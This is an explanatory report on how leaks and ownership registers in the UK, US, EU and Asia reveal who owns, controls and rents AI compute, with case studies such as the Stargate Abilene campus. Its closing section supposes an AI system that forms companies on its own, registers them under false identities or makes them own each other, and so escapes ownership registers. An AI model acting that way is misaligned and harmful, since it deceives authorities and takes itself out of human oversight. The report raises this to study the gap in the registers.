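# How leaks and registers reveal hidden owners of AI compute and AI developers

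## Owning, controlling and using AI compute, and how the owner is hidden

AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. The largest of these data centres cost tens of billions of dollars, and few companies pay for one alone. A landowner, a builder, an investment fund, a bank, a cloud company and an AI developer (a company or laboratory that trains AI models) may each hold a part, often through a company that exists only for that project. Several parties can therefore correctly be called the owner of the chips, and somebody may prefer to keep an owner's identity private.

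Investigators identify hidden owners mainly through public records and leaks. The records include company registers, planning files, court papers and the registers where lenders note their claims on a borrower's assets. Leaks come from people with access to confidential files, as with the law-firm archive behind the Panama Papers of 2016. Journalists and public authorities have long used both against tax evasion, corruption and money laundering. Their use on AI compute and AI developers is recent, and an immediate problem is that people often mean different things by "owner".

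### Owner, controller and user

The legal owner is the person or company whose name is on the shares or the asset. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whoever is named on paper. Under the US Corporate Transparency Act, a beneficial owner is any individual who exercises substantial control over an entity or who owns or controls at least 25% of it, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors. By this definition, a company can have several beneficial owners, and the one with the largest stake may not be the one who controls its decisions.

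A controller is a person or company with the power to decide important matters for a company or an asset, with or without shares in it. Probably the most useful legal definition is *§ 800.208 Control* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The section is part of the rules of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised". This power can come from a majority or dominant minority of votes, board seats, a contract or an informal arrangement to act together.

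In the regulation's worked examples, a foreign fund that buys 7% of a US company's voting shares, along with the right to terminate its significant contracts, controls the company. So does a foreign investor with 9% and certain vetoes, including one over the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and some standard protections for minority shareholders does not. Sorting these three investors by shareholding would put the only one without control first.

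In another example, a US investor holds half of a company and five unrelated foreign investors split the rest. The five control the company if they have an informal arrangement to act together, but not otherwise. The list of shareholders is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it whether the five have control.

The user is whoever runs work on the chips, and often doesn't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as the research group Epoch AI noted in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent most of it from compute providers (companies that rent out AI compute) such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

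### The roles at one data centre

At the campus in Abilene, Texas, different companies hold these roles. It is the first site of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle, the investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Lancium owns the land, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene data*. *Lancium*, an entry in the industry directory Baxtel, adds that the company also owns the electrical infrastructure, and that the developer Crusoe leases the land and builds on it.

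A $15 billion joint venture finances the buildings. Its members are Crusoe, funds run by the asset manager Blue Owl, and the investment platform Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Crusoe (2025). Most of the money is debt. JPMorgan Chase lent $2.3 billion for the first phase of construction, and four months later a group of lenders it led provided $7.1 billion for the second, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025).

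According to a Financial Times report summarised in DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas*, Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years, spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, and lease the computing power to OpenAI. (The same report put the two JPMorgan loans at $9.6 billion in total, slightly more than the $9.4 billion that the other figures add up to.) This fits OpenAI's own account in *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle*, which says that Oracle had begun delivering the racks and that OpenAI was already running early training on them. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents as of November 2026, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single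 Nvidia H100 chip.

Lancium has the land, a joint venture owns the buildings, and Oracle is the tenant and has the chips, which OpenAI uses. JPMorgan and the other lenders have a claim for their money. Who controls the site depends on the decision. The joint venture can sell the buildings, subject to its contracts, while Oracle operates the machines and OpenAI chooses what to train. The lenders can use most of their powers only if a borrower stops paying.

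Imprecise wording hides these distinctions. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle has reportedly placed an order for $40 billion in Nvidia AI* named Crusoe and Blue Owl as the site's owners, which is true of the buildings but omits the land. An accurate account must also treat each building separately, because the campus is not a single unit. In March 2026 Microsoft took on two more buildings next door after OpenAI had declined to expand there, as the Associated Press reported in WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion after OpenAI backs* (2026).

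These parties are all companies or funds, so finding the beneficial owners, the people behind them, would mean tracing the ownership of each one. The official register in the United States would be little help, because companies that report to the securities regulator, such as Oracle, and most pooled investment funds are exempt from it.

### Why the answer matters

Several kinds of law can be applied only if the company that owns or uses the compute can be identified. US export controls require a licence for sending controlled goods to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Affiliates Rule, now suspended, would extend this requirement to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. An exporter who does not know the buyer's parent cannot apply such a rule. Security reviews of investment also depend on knowing who the owners are. According to the law firm Morgan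 Lewis in *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026), governments increasingly treat data centres as critical infrastructure, and CFIUS examines even stakes without control if they bring board seats, governance rights or access to non-public technical information. Safety duties tend to fall on the company that develops a model, so an authority has to know which company that is. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, saw compute as a way to find out, because frontier developers use the most compute and their suppliers can measure it. Authorities must identify the owner to enforce a rule about the chips themselves, and the user to enforce one about a dangerous model. The user may have no legal connection with the site where the chips are kept.

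### Chains of companies

Most of the arrangements that can hide an owner are ordinary tools of finance. For example, setting up a separate company for each project helps keep one failure from bankrupting the parent company. Finding such an arrangement is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that anyone has something to hide.

In a chain, a person owns a company that owns a company that owns the asset. Each company leaves records, because it has to give a name and an address to some office. The state's record for Building 1 at Abilene, Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024), lists the project as "Project Ludicrous" and the owner as "Abilene DC 1, LLC". It doesn't mention Oracle or OpenAI, and the tenant field contains an individual's name and telephone number. But it includes many details that an investigator could search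 for, including the owner's address in Denver, the building's street, Lancium Way, a design firm, a floor area of 484,960 square feet and a cost of $140 million.

Elsewhere in Texas, Haskell County signed a tax agreement with "Haskell DC Owner, LLC", a Delaware company whose name indicates its county and function but not who owns it. State company files often do not identify the owner either. GAO found that most states require some names, such as those of officers or managers, but these people may be neither the beneficial owners nor in substantial control.

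A chain of companies can also reduce a person's economic interest below a reporting threshold while leaving them in control. Suppose a person holds 60% of company A, A holds 60% of B, and B holds 60% of C. If every company paid out all its profits, the person would receive 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 of C's, an economic interest of 21.6%, which is below a 25% threshold. But the person can still decide anything in C that requires only a simple majority. Their 60% of A lets them choose A's board, which casts A's votes in B and chooses B's board, which does the same in C.

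If the stake *s* is the same at each of *n* links, the economic interest is *s* to the power *n*. The interest falls below the threshold at the third link with stakes of 60%, at the fifth with 75% and only at the fourteenth with 90%. Bare majorities reduce the interest fastest, to about 12.5% after three links.

Whether a register catches such a person depends on how its rules count. In October 2022 a law firm asked the European Banking Authority which of three methods the EU's rules required:

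- multiply the stakes down the chain and see whether the result exceeds 25%;
- follow the chain upwards through every link above 25%;
- find a company with more than 25% of the target, then a person with more than 50% of that company.

The firm argued that multiplying the stakes along an ownership chain makes evasion very easy. In its example, stakes of 100%, 100%, 50% and 50% multiply to exactly 25%, so nobody counts as an owner under a rule that requires more than 25%. The firm called real control obvious in this case, which seems too strong, since half the votes can block a decision but not pass one. The question is still under review.

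The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from July 2027, may supersede it. Under Article 52, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024), one multiplies the stakes along each chain of ownership and adds the results, and anyone whose total is 25% or more counts as a beneficial owner. In an example from JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, somebody with 15% through one chain and 15% through another has 30% and therefore counts.

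Alongside this runs a separate test for control, which one can meet with 50% plus one of the shares or votes at each level, or by other means. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) stresses that the control test is no fallback for cases where the ownership test finds nobody: companies have to apply both. Article 54 deals with chains that mix ownership and control. Applied to a few simple chains, from the person at the top down to the company in question, the articles work out like this:

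| Stakes in the chain | Multiplied stake | Beneficial owner under the new EU rules? |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 21.6% | Yes: a majority at every link |
| 60%, then 30% | 18% | Yes: controls a company that holds at least 25% |
| 30%, then 60% | 18% | Yes: holds at least 25% of the controlling company |
| 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% | 25% | Yes: "25% or more" now includes exactly 25% |
| 40%, then 40% | 16% | No, unless control comes by other means |

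Countries have differed in how they trace indirect ownership. In Germany, according to Deloitte Legal's *Geldwaesche Compliance Teil 3*, the accepted approach has been to look for a majority at each level and to forbid multiplying the percentages. If two people each own half of a company that owns all of C, multiplication gives each of them 50% of C and makes both beneficial owners, but neither has the majority required under the German approach.

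The term "substantial control" in US law covers the holder of the three 60% stakes, but few entities now have to report. In March 2025 the Treasury bureau that runs the US register exempted domestic companies and US persons from reporting, and GAO estimates that this released over 99% of the entities that previously had to report.

### Nominees and changed names

These calculations assume that the named holders are the real owners. A nominee holds shares or a directorship in its own name on behalf of somebody else, so the calculation gives the correct percentages but assigns them to the wrong person.

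A nominee arrangement usually leaves a second document, because a real owner who wants an enforceable claim on the shares needs some agreement with the nominee. A lawyer or company-formation agent tends to keep a copy, which makes leaks from such firms valuable. Public records offer weaker signs, such as one person serving as director of dozens of unrelated companies. Under the European Union's *Article 10 Central beneficial ownership registers* (2024), member states must keep information on nominee arrangements in their central registers. The registers will include nominees who report themselves or whose companies report them, but it is hard to see how they will identify the rest without some other source to check against.

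A simple change of company name can also defeat a search by name. On Crusoe's website, the October 2024 announcement of the first joint venture at Abilene (Crusoe, 2024) comes from "Crusoe Technologies LLC", but the copy that Crusoe sent out through the Business Wire news service comes from "Crusoe Energy Systems LLC". The company seems to have changed its name and later updated the announcement on its website. A researcher who had only the newer name could miss every older contract, permit and lawsuit, even though nobody concealed anything. The older name survives in outside copies, which a company cannot edit, and the change can be traced in the company register, where the registration number normally stays the same.

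### Funds and loans

A pooled investment fund collects money from many investors and puts a manager in charge of it. Many funds are partnerships, in which limited partners supply most of the money and a general partner makes the decisions. In CFIUS's example, two limited partners hold 49% each, and a general partner holds 2% and has sole authority, so the general partner alone controls the fund. If the limited partners can also veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three have control. The percentages alone therefore reveal almost nothing about who controls a fund, and the agreement that sets out the partners' rights is normally private.

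The EU's new regulation has a separate test for funds. It defines a fund's beneficial owners as the people who hold 25% or more of the units, can define or influence the investment policy, or control the fund's activities in some other way. An investor can lawfully avoid meeting any of these criteria. Morgan Lewis notes that sovereign wealth funds investing in data centres as limited partners may choose to be passive enough to limit CFIUS's jurisdiction. A fund's investors are much harder to identify than its manager, who typically answers to a financial regulator and tends to announce deals publicly.

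A fund's percentage stake can reveal little about who controls a data centre, as Meta's Hyperion shows. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% and Meta owns 20%, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025), yet Meta manages the construction and the property and is also the tenant. Meta announced that its leases have an initial term of four years and that it guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operations, so it may owe the venture a capped payment if it leaves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes ownership informally, without strict legal criteria, and mentions Hyperion as a case where outside investors will share ownership of compute that it credits to a technology company. That approach seems better for identifying who controls the computing power, but it would be the wrong one for tracing the money.

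Hyperion also raised money by borrowing. The venture has its own name, Beignet, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of its bonds, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025). A search of bond listings for "Meta" or "Hyperion" could easily miss the bonds.

A lender can have a great deal of power over a company without appearing on any list of its shareholders. Loan contracts commonly restrict the sale of major assets, new debt and large spending, all of which are on CFIUS's list of the important matters that a controller decides. If the borrower defaults, a lender with a claim on the whole business may be able to take all of it. Someone could therefore back a company without owning it on paper by lending to it.

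Secured loans can work against secrecy, because lenders often need to record their security interest (their legal claim on the assets) in a public register to get priority over other creditors. But the entry may show only an agent or trustee for the people who put up the money, and a bond issue spreads the lending among many investors. Project Finance International's *DC deals go short* reported that Applied Digital, a data-centre company, sold $2.15 billion of senior secured notes for a site in North Dakota through a special-purpose company called APLD ComputeCo. The names of the four banks that ran the sale are public, but a list of the buyers would be harder to get.

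### Rented compute

Anyone who rents chips can do without these ways of hiding ownership, because even a complete ownership record would not show a renter. Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that Chinese organisations did not need to own export-controlled US chips if they could use them through the cloud, and that US cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI compute.

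Rentals can form chains too. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it on to its own customers. In its ownership estimates, Epoch AI deliberately traces compute only as far as the cloud company.

The users of AI compute can be traced through their accounts with the provider. Compute providers bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much each customer uses, and they can restrict or stop the service at any time. The evidence on users is therefore rather good, but nearly all of it is private, and the public sees only what the parties choose to release. On an earnings call in September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene "to the customer". Everyone on the call could tell that this was OpenAI, because it had been advertising the project for more than a year. If OpenAI had kept quiet,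 Oracle's statement would not have identified it.

### Concealed owners and unread files

An owner may be unknown for two different reasons, which look alike to anyone who doesn't know the name. The owner may be concealed, so that no public document, alone or combined with others, leads to the name. Exposure then requires a leak, a whistleblower (a person who reports wrongdoing they learned of through their work) or an authority with the legal power to demand papers. Or the name, or a path to it, may be in a public file that nobody has read or connected with other records. Finding it then takes time, some skill and a reason to look in the particular office that holds the file.

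The press named the tenant of the Abilene campus, but two announcements of the deal did not. In May 2025 Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, published *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), which described the campus as fully leased to "a Fortune 100 hyperscaler tenant", meaning one of the largest cloud companies. Crusoe's announcement of the same deal didn't name the tenant either. Commercial Observer named Oracle in the headline of its story on the financing.

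The filing for Project Ludicrous is another example. Texas registered it on 4 September 2024, nearly six weeks before Crusoe announced the first joint venture, but few people were probably reading the state's accessibility filings for AI news. Epoch AI later used the completion date in one of them to help work out when the second building at Abilene started up.

Some cases fall between the two. A register may hold the right name but be closed to the public, as many EU registers partly have been since the Court of Justice struck down unrestricted access in November 2022. The state then knows the owner, but journalists do not. Conversely, a county tax office can hold a name that export-control officials have never seen, because governments do not read all their own files. The compute is still undeclared, since the authority entitled to know its owner has not been told.

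More leaks will not help if the owner's name was in a public file all along, and an owner whose name is in no file will not be found through better registers. Calling an owner "hidden" is also close to an accusation, which is unfair to one who filed every form correctly. Arguments about buyers of Nvidia chips such as Megaspeed and RiCloud are partly about whether the label is fair. A reasonable test is whether a stranger could have found the name using only public documents from before the exposure. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. For example, a reader who already suspects Crusoe can quickly connect it to "Abilene DC 1, LLC".

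## Company registers and registers of beneficial owners

Most countries keep a company register, an official list that gives each company's number, address and directors, and often its shareholders. It records legal owners, so if a holding company has all the shares in a data-centre company, the holding company is the correct entry. Anyone looking for the people behind it has to look up the holding company next, perhaps in another country. A register of beneficial owners should shorten the search by naming the person at the end of the chain. The UK launched one in April 2016, the month the Panama Papers appeared, and Transparency International's *Panama Papers* counts the registers that followed elsewhere among the reforms that the leak set off.

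### How an entry gets onto the register

The steps are easiest to follow in the UK, where one agency, Companies House, runs both registers and anybody can read them for free. The company itself supplies the names of its "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, and has to confirm them on formation and once a year after that. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines these people as those who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influence key decisions.

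*Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* (Jofre and Knobel, 2025) notes that public entries give the size of a stake only as a range, such as 25–50% or 50–75%. This makes it hard to calculate someone's economic interest through a long chain of companies. A person with a stake of 50–75% at each of three links could have an economic interest anywhere from 12.5% to about 42%.

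A company may also name another company instead of a person, if the other company is on the UK register and discloses its own owners. In Jofre and Knobel's example, Sophia owns Entity 1, which owns Company A. Nobody has hidden Sophia's ownership, but Company A's entry shows only Entity 1, so a reader has to check Entity 1's entry to find her.

For most of the register's life, Companies House published more or less what companies sent in. Since March 2024 it has had the power to query or reject filings that look wrong and to remove false entries without waiting for a complaint, according to Companies House's *Then and now* (2025). Under the older approach, the register listed a woman called Elizabeth Newman as the controller of two crypto exchanges, Zedcex and Zedxion, which the analytics firm TRM Labs linked to about $1 billion in transfers to people and entities affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary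 Guard. Reporters at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project found that somebody had invented Newman to hide the real owner, a convicted embezzler. The UK register already recorded beneficial owners, and Newman's name was in the field meant for the controller. The case therefore shows that a register of beneficial owners can contain false entries, although Indicator, a publication on online investigations, presents it as a warning that a company register is no substitute for one.

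### Identity checks in the UK

Since 18 November 2025, directors and people with significant control have had to prove who they are. According to Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026), they receive a personal code after passing an identity check, either with Companies House or with an authorised firm such as an accountant. They then use the code to link themselves to each of their positions, which the register marks as verified.

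By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the identity check requirements and another 11.4% were on a path to compliance or enforcement, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, about 83% of those on the register.

It should now be much harder to register an invented person like Newman. A real person who lends their name to someone else would still pass, because the check confirms that the person exists but not that they own the company. Companies House lists front directors, circular ownership and complicit service firms among the common forms of abuse. Complicit firms are a concern because service firms carry out some of the checks. They had completed 783,000 by the end of March 2026, by which time Companies House had suspended 74 firms and struck off 56.

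The penalties so far have been small. ABC Money reports 131 convictions of companies or officers who failed to file the annual statement, with an unverified identity as an aggravating factor, and total fines of £32,745, or about £250 each. In September 2026 a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307 in the first prosecutions over verification itself. A single advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so nobody hiding a data centre full of them would worry about such fines. (Knowingly filing false information is a separate and more serious offence, which can carry a prison sentence.)

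Enforcement is weakest against the owners. In November, the law firm Brodies noted in *First Prosecutions For Failure To Complete ID Verification* (2026) that it knew of no publicised action against a person with significant control, and that neither the company nor its directors commit an offence if such a person fails to verify their identity. An unverified director's acts for the company also remain legally valid.

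The UK has a much stronger sanction for land. Foreign companies that own British property must name their beneficial owners in a separate public Register of Overseas Entities, and those that don't comply cannot easily sell, lease or borrow against the property. These restrictions would hurt a data centre, which depends on leases and loans. They don't apply to a foreign company that only puts its chips in somebody else's building.

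### How accurate the registers are

Nobody knows what share of register entries is false, because nobody has a list of the true owners to compare them with. Researchers have instead measured how often entries are missing, look odd or have needed correction, which is easier to observe.

In an early study, the campaign group Global Witness and volunteer data scientists searched the UK register for mistakes and compared it with other datasets. Two years after the register's launch, 87% of companies, almost 3.6 million, had named at least one beneficial owner, but thousands had made highly suspicious entries or had not complied. Not all of the other 13% were at fault, since a company with, for example, five unrelated shareholders holding 20% each may have nobody to name.

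The figures for foreign-owned property were worse. Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023), in *Catch Me If You Can*, combined Companies House and Land Registry data on 152,000 properties in England and Wales held by overseas entities. For 71% of them, essential information about the beneficial owners was missing or not public. Some of these gaps were legal, and the figure predates later reforms. The register still withholds most information about trusts, for example, but since August 2025 people who meet certain requirements have been able to apply for it.

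Companies House's own figures are harder to interpret. In the year to March 2025, it challenged 100,400 companies over items that included 55,100 addresses of people with significant control, according to Rocca's *Companies House claims new powers are yielding real world impact*. Staff presumably targeted suspicious filings first, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole register. Identity verification has led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). That is about 0.6% of verified appointments, but it counts only the mistakes that an identity check can reveal.

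In the fortnight after verification became compulsory, Companies House accepted 18,200 changes to people with significant control, 96% more than a year earlier, and applications to dissolve companies rose 24% over the following months. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that in 2020, after Luxembourg opened its register, more companies were deregistered there than registered for the first time on record. Some of these owners may have been trying to avoid scrutiny. Others were probably correcting paperwork they had neglected for years, and the totals do not separate the two groups.

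When a peer asked how accurate the UK register had become, the minister cited measures such as up-to-date filings, verified identities and corrections (Parallel Parliament, *Companies House*, 2026). A register could do well on all of these and still name the wrong owners. A better test would be to draw a random sample of companies and demand the share agreements, bank mandates and loan contracts behind each entry.

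Using a June 2024 copy of the UK register, Jofre and Knobel established what normal ownership looks like and then searched for outliers: companies with no human owner, individuals linked to an exceptional number of companies, and pairs of owners who split the shares 99 to 1. They looked for outliers because ordinary checks, such as required fields, sworn declarations and discrepancy reports from banks, mostly catch contradictions within one company's records, and so can miss a falsehood that several companies report consistently. An outlier is still only a lead, and the search would miss a careful owner with one nominee and one ordinary-looking company.

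### The United States

The US was late to adopt a register of beneficial owners and has now mostly abandoned it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021, and reporting began three years later. About 32 million companies were supposed to report their owners to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. Only the authorities and, with the customer's consent, banks were to have access to the filings. Court injunctions interrupted reporting within a year, and an interim exemption in March 2025 left only about 20,000 companies, all foreign, with a duty to report.

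On 11 August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent. According to the lawyers Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to file, and they name only the owners who are not US persons. A foreign investment fund whose controllers are all US persons does not have to name anyone. FinCEN will also delete, all at once, the data it already holds on domestic companies and US individuals, so later investigators will not be able to use the filings from 2024.

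The remaining duty to report owners is easy to avoid. As GAO notes, a foreigner can generally form a US company the same way a resident can, and that company is exempt even if foreigners own all of it. A foreign company that buys AI chips has to report its owners if it registers to do business in Texas, but not if it sets up a new Delaware company to hold the chips.

In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule spares millions of law-abiding businesses a burden "without compromising our national security". GAO had recommended in May that the Treasury work out how to fill the gap the exemptions left, but the Treasury disagreed.

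Other US records only partly show who owns a private company. Only thirty states ask for the name and address of a limited liability company's members or managers, and most states don't collect the names of a corporation's shareholders. A company applying for a federal tax number names one "responsible party". Banks must still identify a company's beneficial owners when it first opens an account, but since February 2026 they no longer have to repeat this for every new account. The best US information on a private company's owners may therefore be in its bank's files, which investigators need legal powers or a leak to see.

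### The European Union

EU law on public access to beneficial ownership registers has changed direction twice. A 2015 directive created the registers but gave members of the public access only if they could show a "legitimate interest", which it left each country to define. A 2018 amendment opened company entries to everyone. In November 2022, the Court of Justice struck down general access in *WM and Sovim*, a pair of cases from Luxembourg. The Court accepted that fighting money laundering is an aim of the highest importance, but held that open registers let an unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances, and that the owner loses control of the information once others have copied it. At least eight countries closed their registers to the public straight away, according to Transparency International EU.

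The Court also said that journalists and civil society groups who work against money laundering have a legitimate interest. The EU's Sixth Anti-Money Laundering Directive, passed in 2024, builds on this by presuming such an interest for journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering or related crimes, and for people who may do business with the company. They should get an answer to a request for access within 12 working days and be able to search the whole register, including past owners. Past owners matter in tracing hidden control because a current entry doesn't show who held the shares when the company bought its chips.

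Countries had until 10 July 2026 to write these rules into national law. Eighteen of the 27 had not reported doing so in full, and on 25 September the European Commission opened proceedings against them. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) checked what each had done by the end of November. Austria had new rules in force, Greece had passed a law that was not yet in operation, and Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament. It found no new step in eleven countries, though some of them, such as France and Luxembourg, already had some kind of access procedure.

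Countries that have a procedure for requesting access may still refuse or fail to reply. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* reports that the organization applied for access in 14 countries in 2025. Sweden granted it at once, and France and Austria took about 20 days. Hungary refused after four months. Ireland refused the same day because the applicants could not link the company to a convicted person or to assets in a high-risk country. Germany had not replied after about half a year. Most online portals required an electronic identity card from an EU country, and no register supplied historical data.

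Ireland later dropped its condition, and its registrar has had to meet the 12-day limit since 10 November 2026. But Kyckr, which sells access to register data, tested all 27 registers in July and August 2026 and concluded that people outside the EU could in practice use only 12 of them.

The directive also requires the interest to concern money laundering, terrorist financing or the crimes behind them, which limits its use for people interested in AI compute. A reporter who suspects a data-centre company of laundering money should qualify, but a researcher who only wants to know who controls the chips would have to make a case for access. A compute provider could perhaps use the provision on business partners to check a prospective customer. Egan and Heim wanted providers to do roughly this, though for a different purpose.

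The Court has begun to apply its privacy reasoning to ordinary company registers. Latvia published the names, contact addresses and holdings of all shareholders in public limited companies, and let anyone download them in bulk. Seventeen minority shareholders objected, and in September 2026 the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such unconditional publication (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24*, 2026). If countries respond by hiding shareholder lists in general, investigators could also lose access to the names of legal owners, which they have so far relied on when they could not get the beneficial owner's name.

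Some countries have still kept their registers of beneficial owners open. Latvia publishes beneficial owners by default and lets owners at risk apply to be hidden. Estonia postponed a plan to close its register in July 2026, according to ERR News' *Estonia's regulation to hide beneficial owners postponed*.

### Singapore, Malaysia and China

Singapore and Malaysia host many AI chips, and Chinese companies are among the customers that US export controls are meant to stop. Singapore, Malaysia and China all collect the names of beneficial owners, but none makes them public.

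| Country | What anyone can look up | What the authorities hold |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Directors and shareholders, for a small fee; since 2025, also whether they are nominees | Controllers with more than 25%, and the people behind nominees |
| Malaysia | Directors and shareholders, for a small fee | Beneficial owners with 20% or more, under rules in force since 2024 |
| China | The legal representative (the person who can bind the company) and, for most limited companies, the shareholders | Beneficial owners with 25% or more, under rules in force since November 2024 |

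An outsider therefore has to work from the company registers, which are most useful when the shareholder is a person or another local company. When the shareholder is a company in the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands, the search moves to a jurisdiction that publishes much less. Journalists who applied for ownership data in the Cayman Islands have waited months for a reply, according to Transparency International UK, and they have to name the company they are asking about. They can't search by a person's name to see what that person owns, as anyone can in the UK.

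Directors' names can mislead too. Every Singapore company needs at least one director who lives in Singapore, so foreign owners often hire one from a company-services firm. The new label for nominees helps because it shows that somebody else is giving the instructions, even though the authorities don't publish that person's name. As in the EU, nominees are labelled only if someone reports them.

China's official company register is free and detailed, and it includes a history of changes in shareholders and managers, but it is hard to reach from abroad. The site is in Chinese and does not always load for foreign users. From about 2022, commercial databases that repackage its records, such as Qichacha and Wind, also cut back what customers outside mainland China could see. An investigator who finds in Singapore's register that a chip buyer has a Chinese parent may then need somebody in China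 to look up the parent.

### Privacy and cost

The most successful objection to public registers in court is that they expose people to criminals. A register can help a kidnapper, blackmailer or fraudster choose a target, and the owner's family may be at risk too. Transparency International EU replies that the entries show neither a person's net worth nor the company's assets, that owners can usually give a business address, and that there is no evidence of disclosure causing such harm. The first point seems the weakest, because anyone who learns that a person owns a valuable company can roughly estimate their wealth. The lack of evidence of harm is a better argument, but it doesn't answer the Court, which treats the exposure itself as a serious interference that governments must justify.

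One compromise is to publish most entries and hide those of people in danger. The UK lets people remove their home address, signature and exact day of birth from public view in most cases. EU law allows exemptions for owners who face a disproportionate risk of violence or extortion, and the Court has to decide how specific to the individual that risk must be. According to MLex's *Limits on access to beneficial ownership data face EU top court review* (2026), the Court must also decide in the same case whether national security can justify hiding an owner. The ruling could matter for data centres that do government work.

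Access by legitimate interest is the other compromise, and in May 2026 the Court confirmed that it is compatible with privacy rights. The campaign group Tax Justice Network argues that the EU has already tried it, and opened the registers in 2018 because it had failed. The refusals and long waits that Transparency International experienced support this, although they predate the new deadlines and rights of appeal. Even a prompt system would hinder some discoveries that an open register allows. In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International used Slovakia's public register to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. Discoveries like this come from people who search freely, often in another country's records, before they could explain to an official what they expect to find.

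The argument about cost prevailed in the US. Each filing may be short, but 32 million companies have to learn about the rule, and nearly all of them have nothing to hide. Defenders of registers answer that the work is easy for most companies, and the UK average of 1.13 beneficial owners per company in Global Witness's study supports this. Jofre and Knobel add that lower thresholds would cost little more. If a company knows that Mary owns 40%, it still has to trace the other 60% to rule out another large owner and to find out whether Mary holds more indirectly. This is a good argument for lowering an existing register's threshold, but it doesn't address the fixed cost of having a register.

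The UK government values the data on its company register at £1–3 billion a year. Much of that value probably comes from routine uses such as credit checks, so the figure is little help in judging what the names of beneficial owners are worth.

### A company run by an AI system

All these registers are built on the assumption that there is a human being to find. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, allows only a natural person to be a beneficial owner. The Tax Justice Network has considered what happens if an AI system runs the company. Two of its four cases are new forms of familiar problems, in which a person uses AI to forge an identity or to set up companies in bulk but remains in control. In the third, a person founds a company and leaves every decision to an AI system. In the fourth, somebody asks an AI system to make money, and the system itself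 decides to form and run companies.

The founder in the third case seems to have some real control, although the Tax Justice Network doubts it, especially if the founder lacks technical knowledge and simply pays for the service. A founder who holds all the shares can dismiss the directors and shut the company down, and under the CFIUS definition such power counts as control even if it is never used. The founder would also meet the 25% ownership test.

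The fourth case is harder because there may be no human shareholder. The AI system could register a company under a false identity, or set up two companies that own each other. Investigators normally resolve circular ownership by finding out who signs the contracts and manages the bank account, but here that might be the AI system.

Under some existing rules, a register would list a name even when a company cannot identify a beneficial owner. In Malta, such a company ordinarily reports a senior manager, according to Mondaq's *Malta's Beneficial Ownership Regime After Legal Notice 184 Of 2026*. The register would then look complete, but the manager might be a hired director who makes no decisions.

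The Tax Justice Network proposes counting anyone who benefits from a company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Colombia's definition already includes benefits such as the right to dividends, but the UK's does not. The UK register mainly records control, and Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* points out that people who receive the money can stay off it. A test of benefit would identify the person who told the AI system to make money, if the money reaches them. It would identify nobody if the system kept all the earnings in the company and spent them on more compute.

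## Loan, customs, planning and court records

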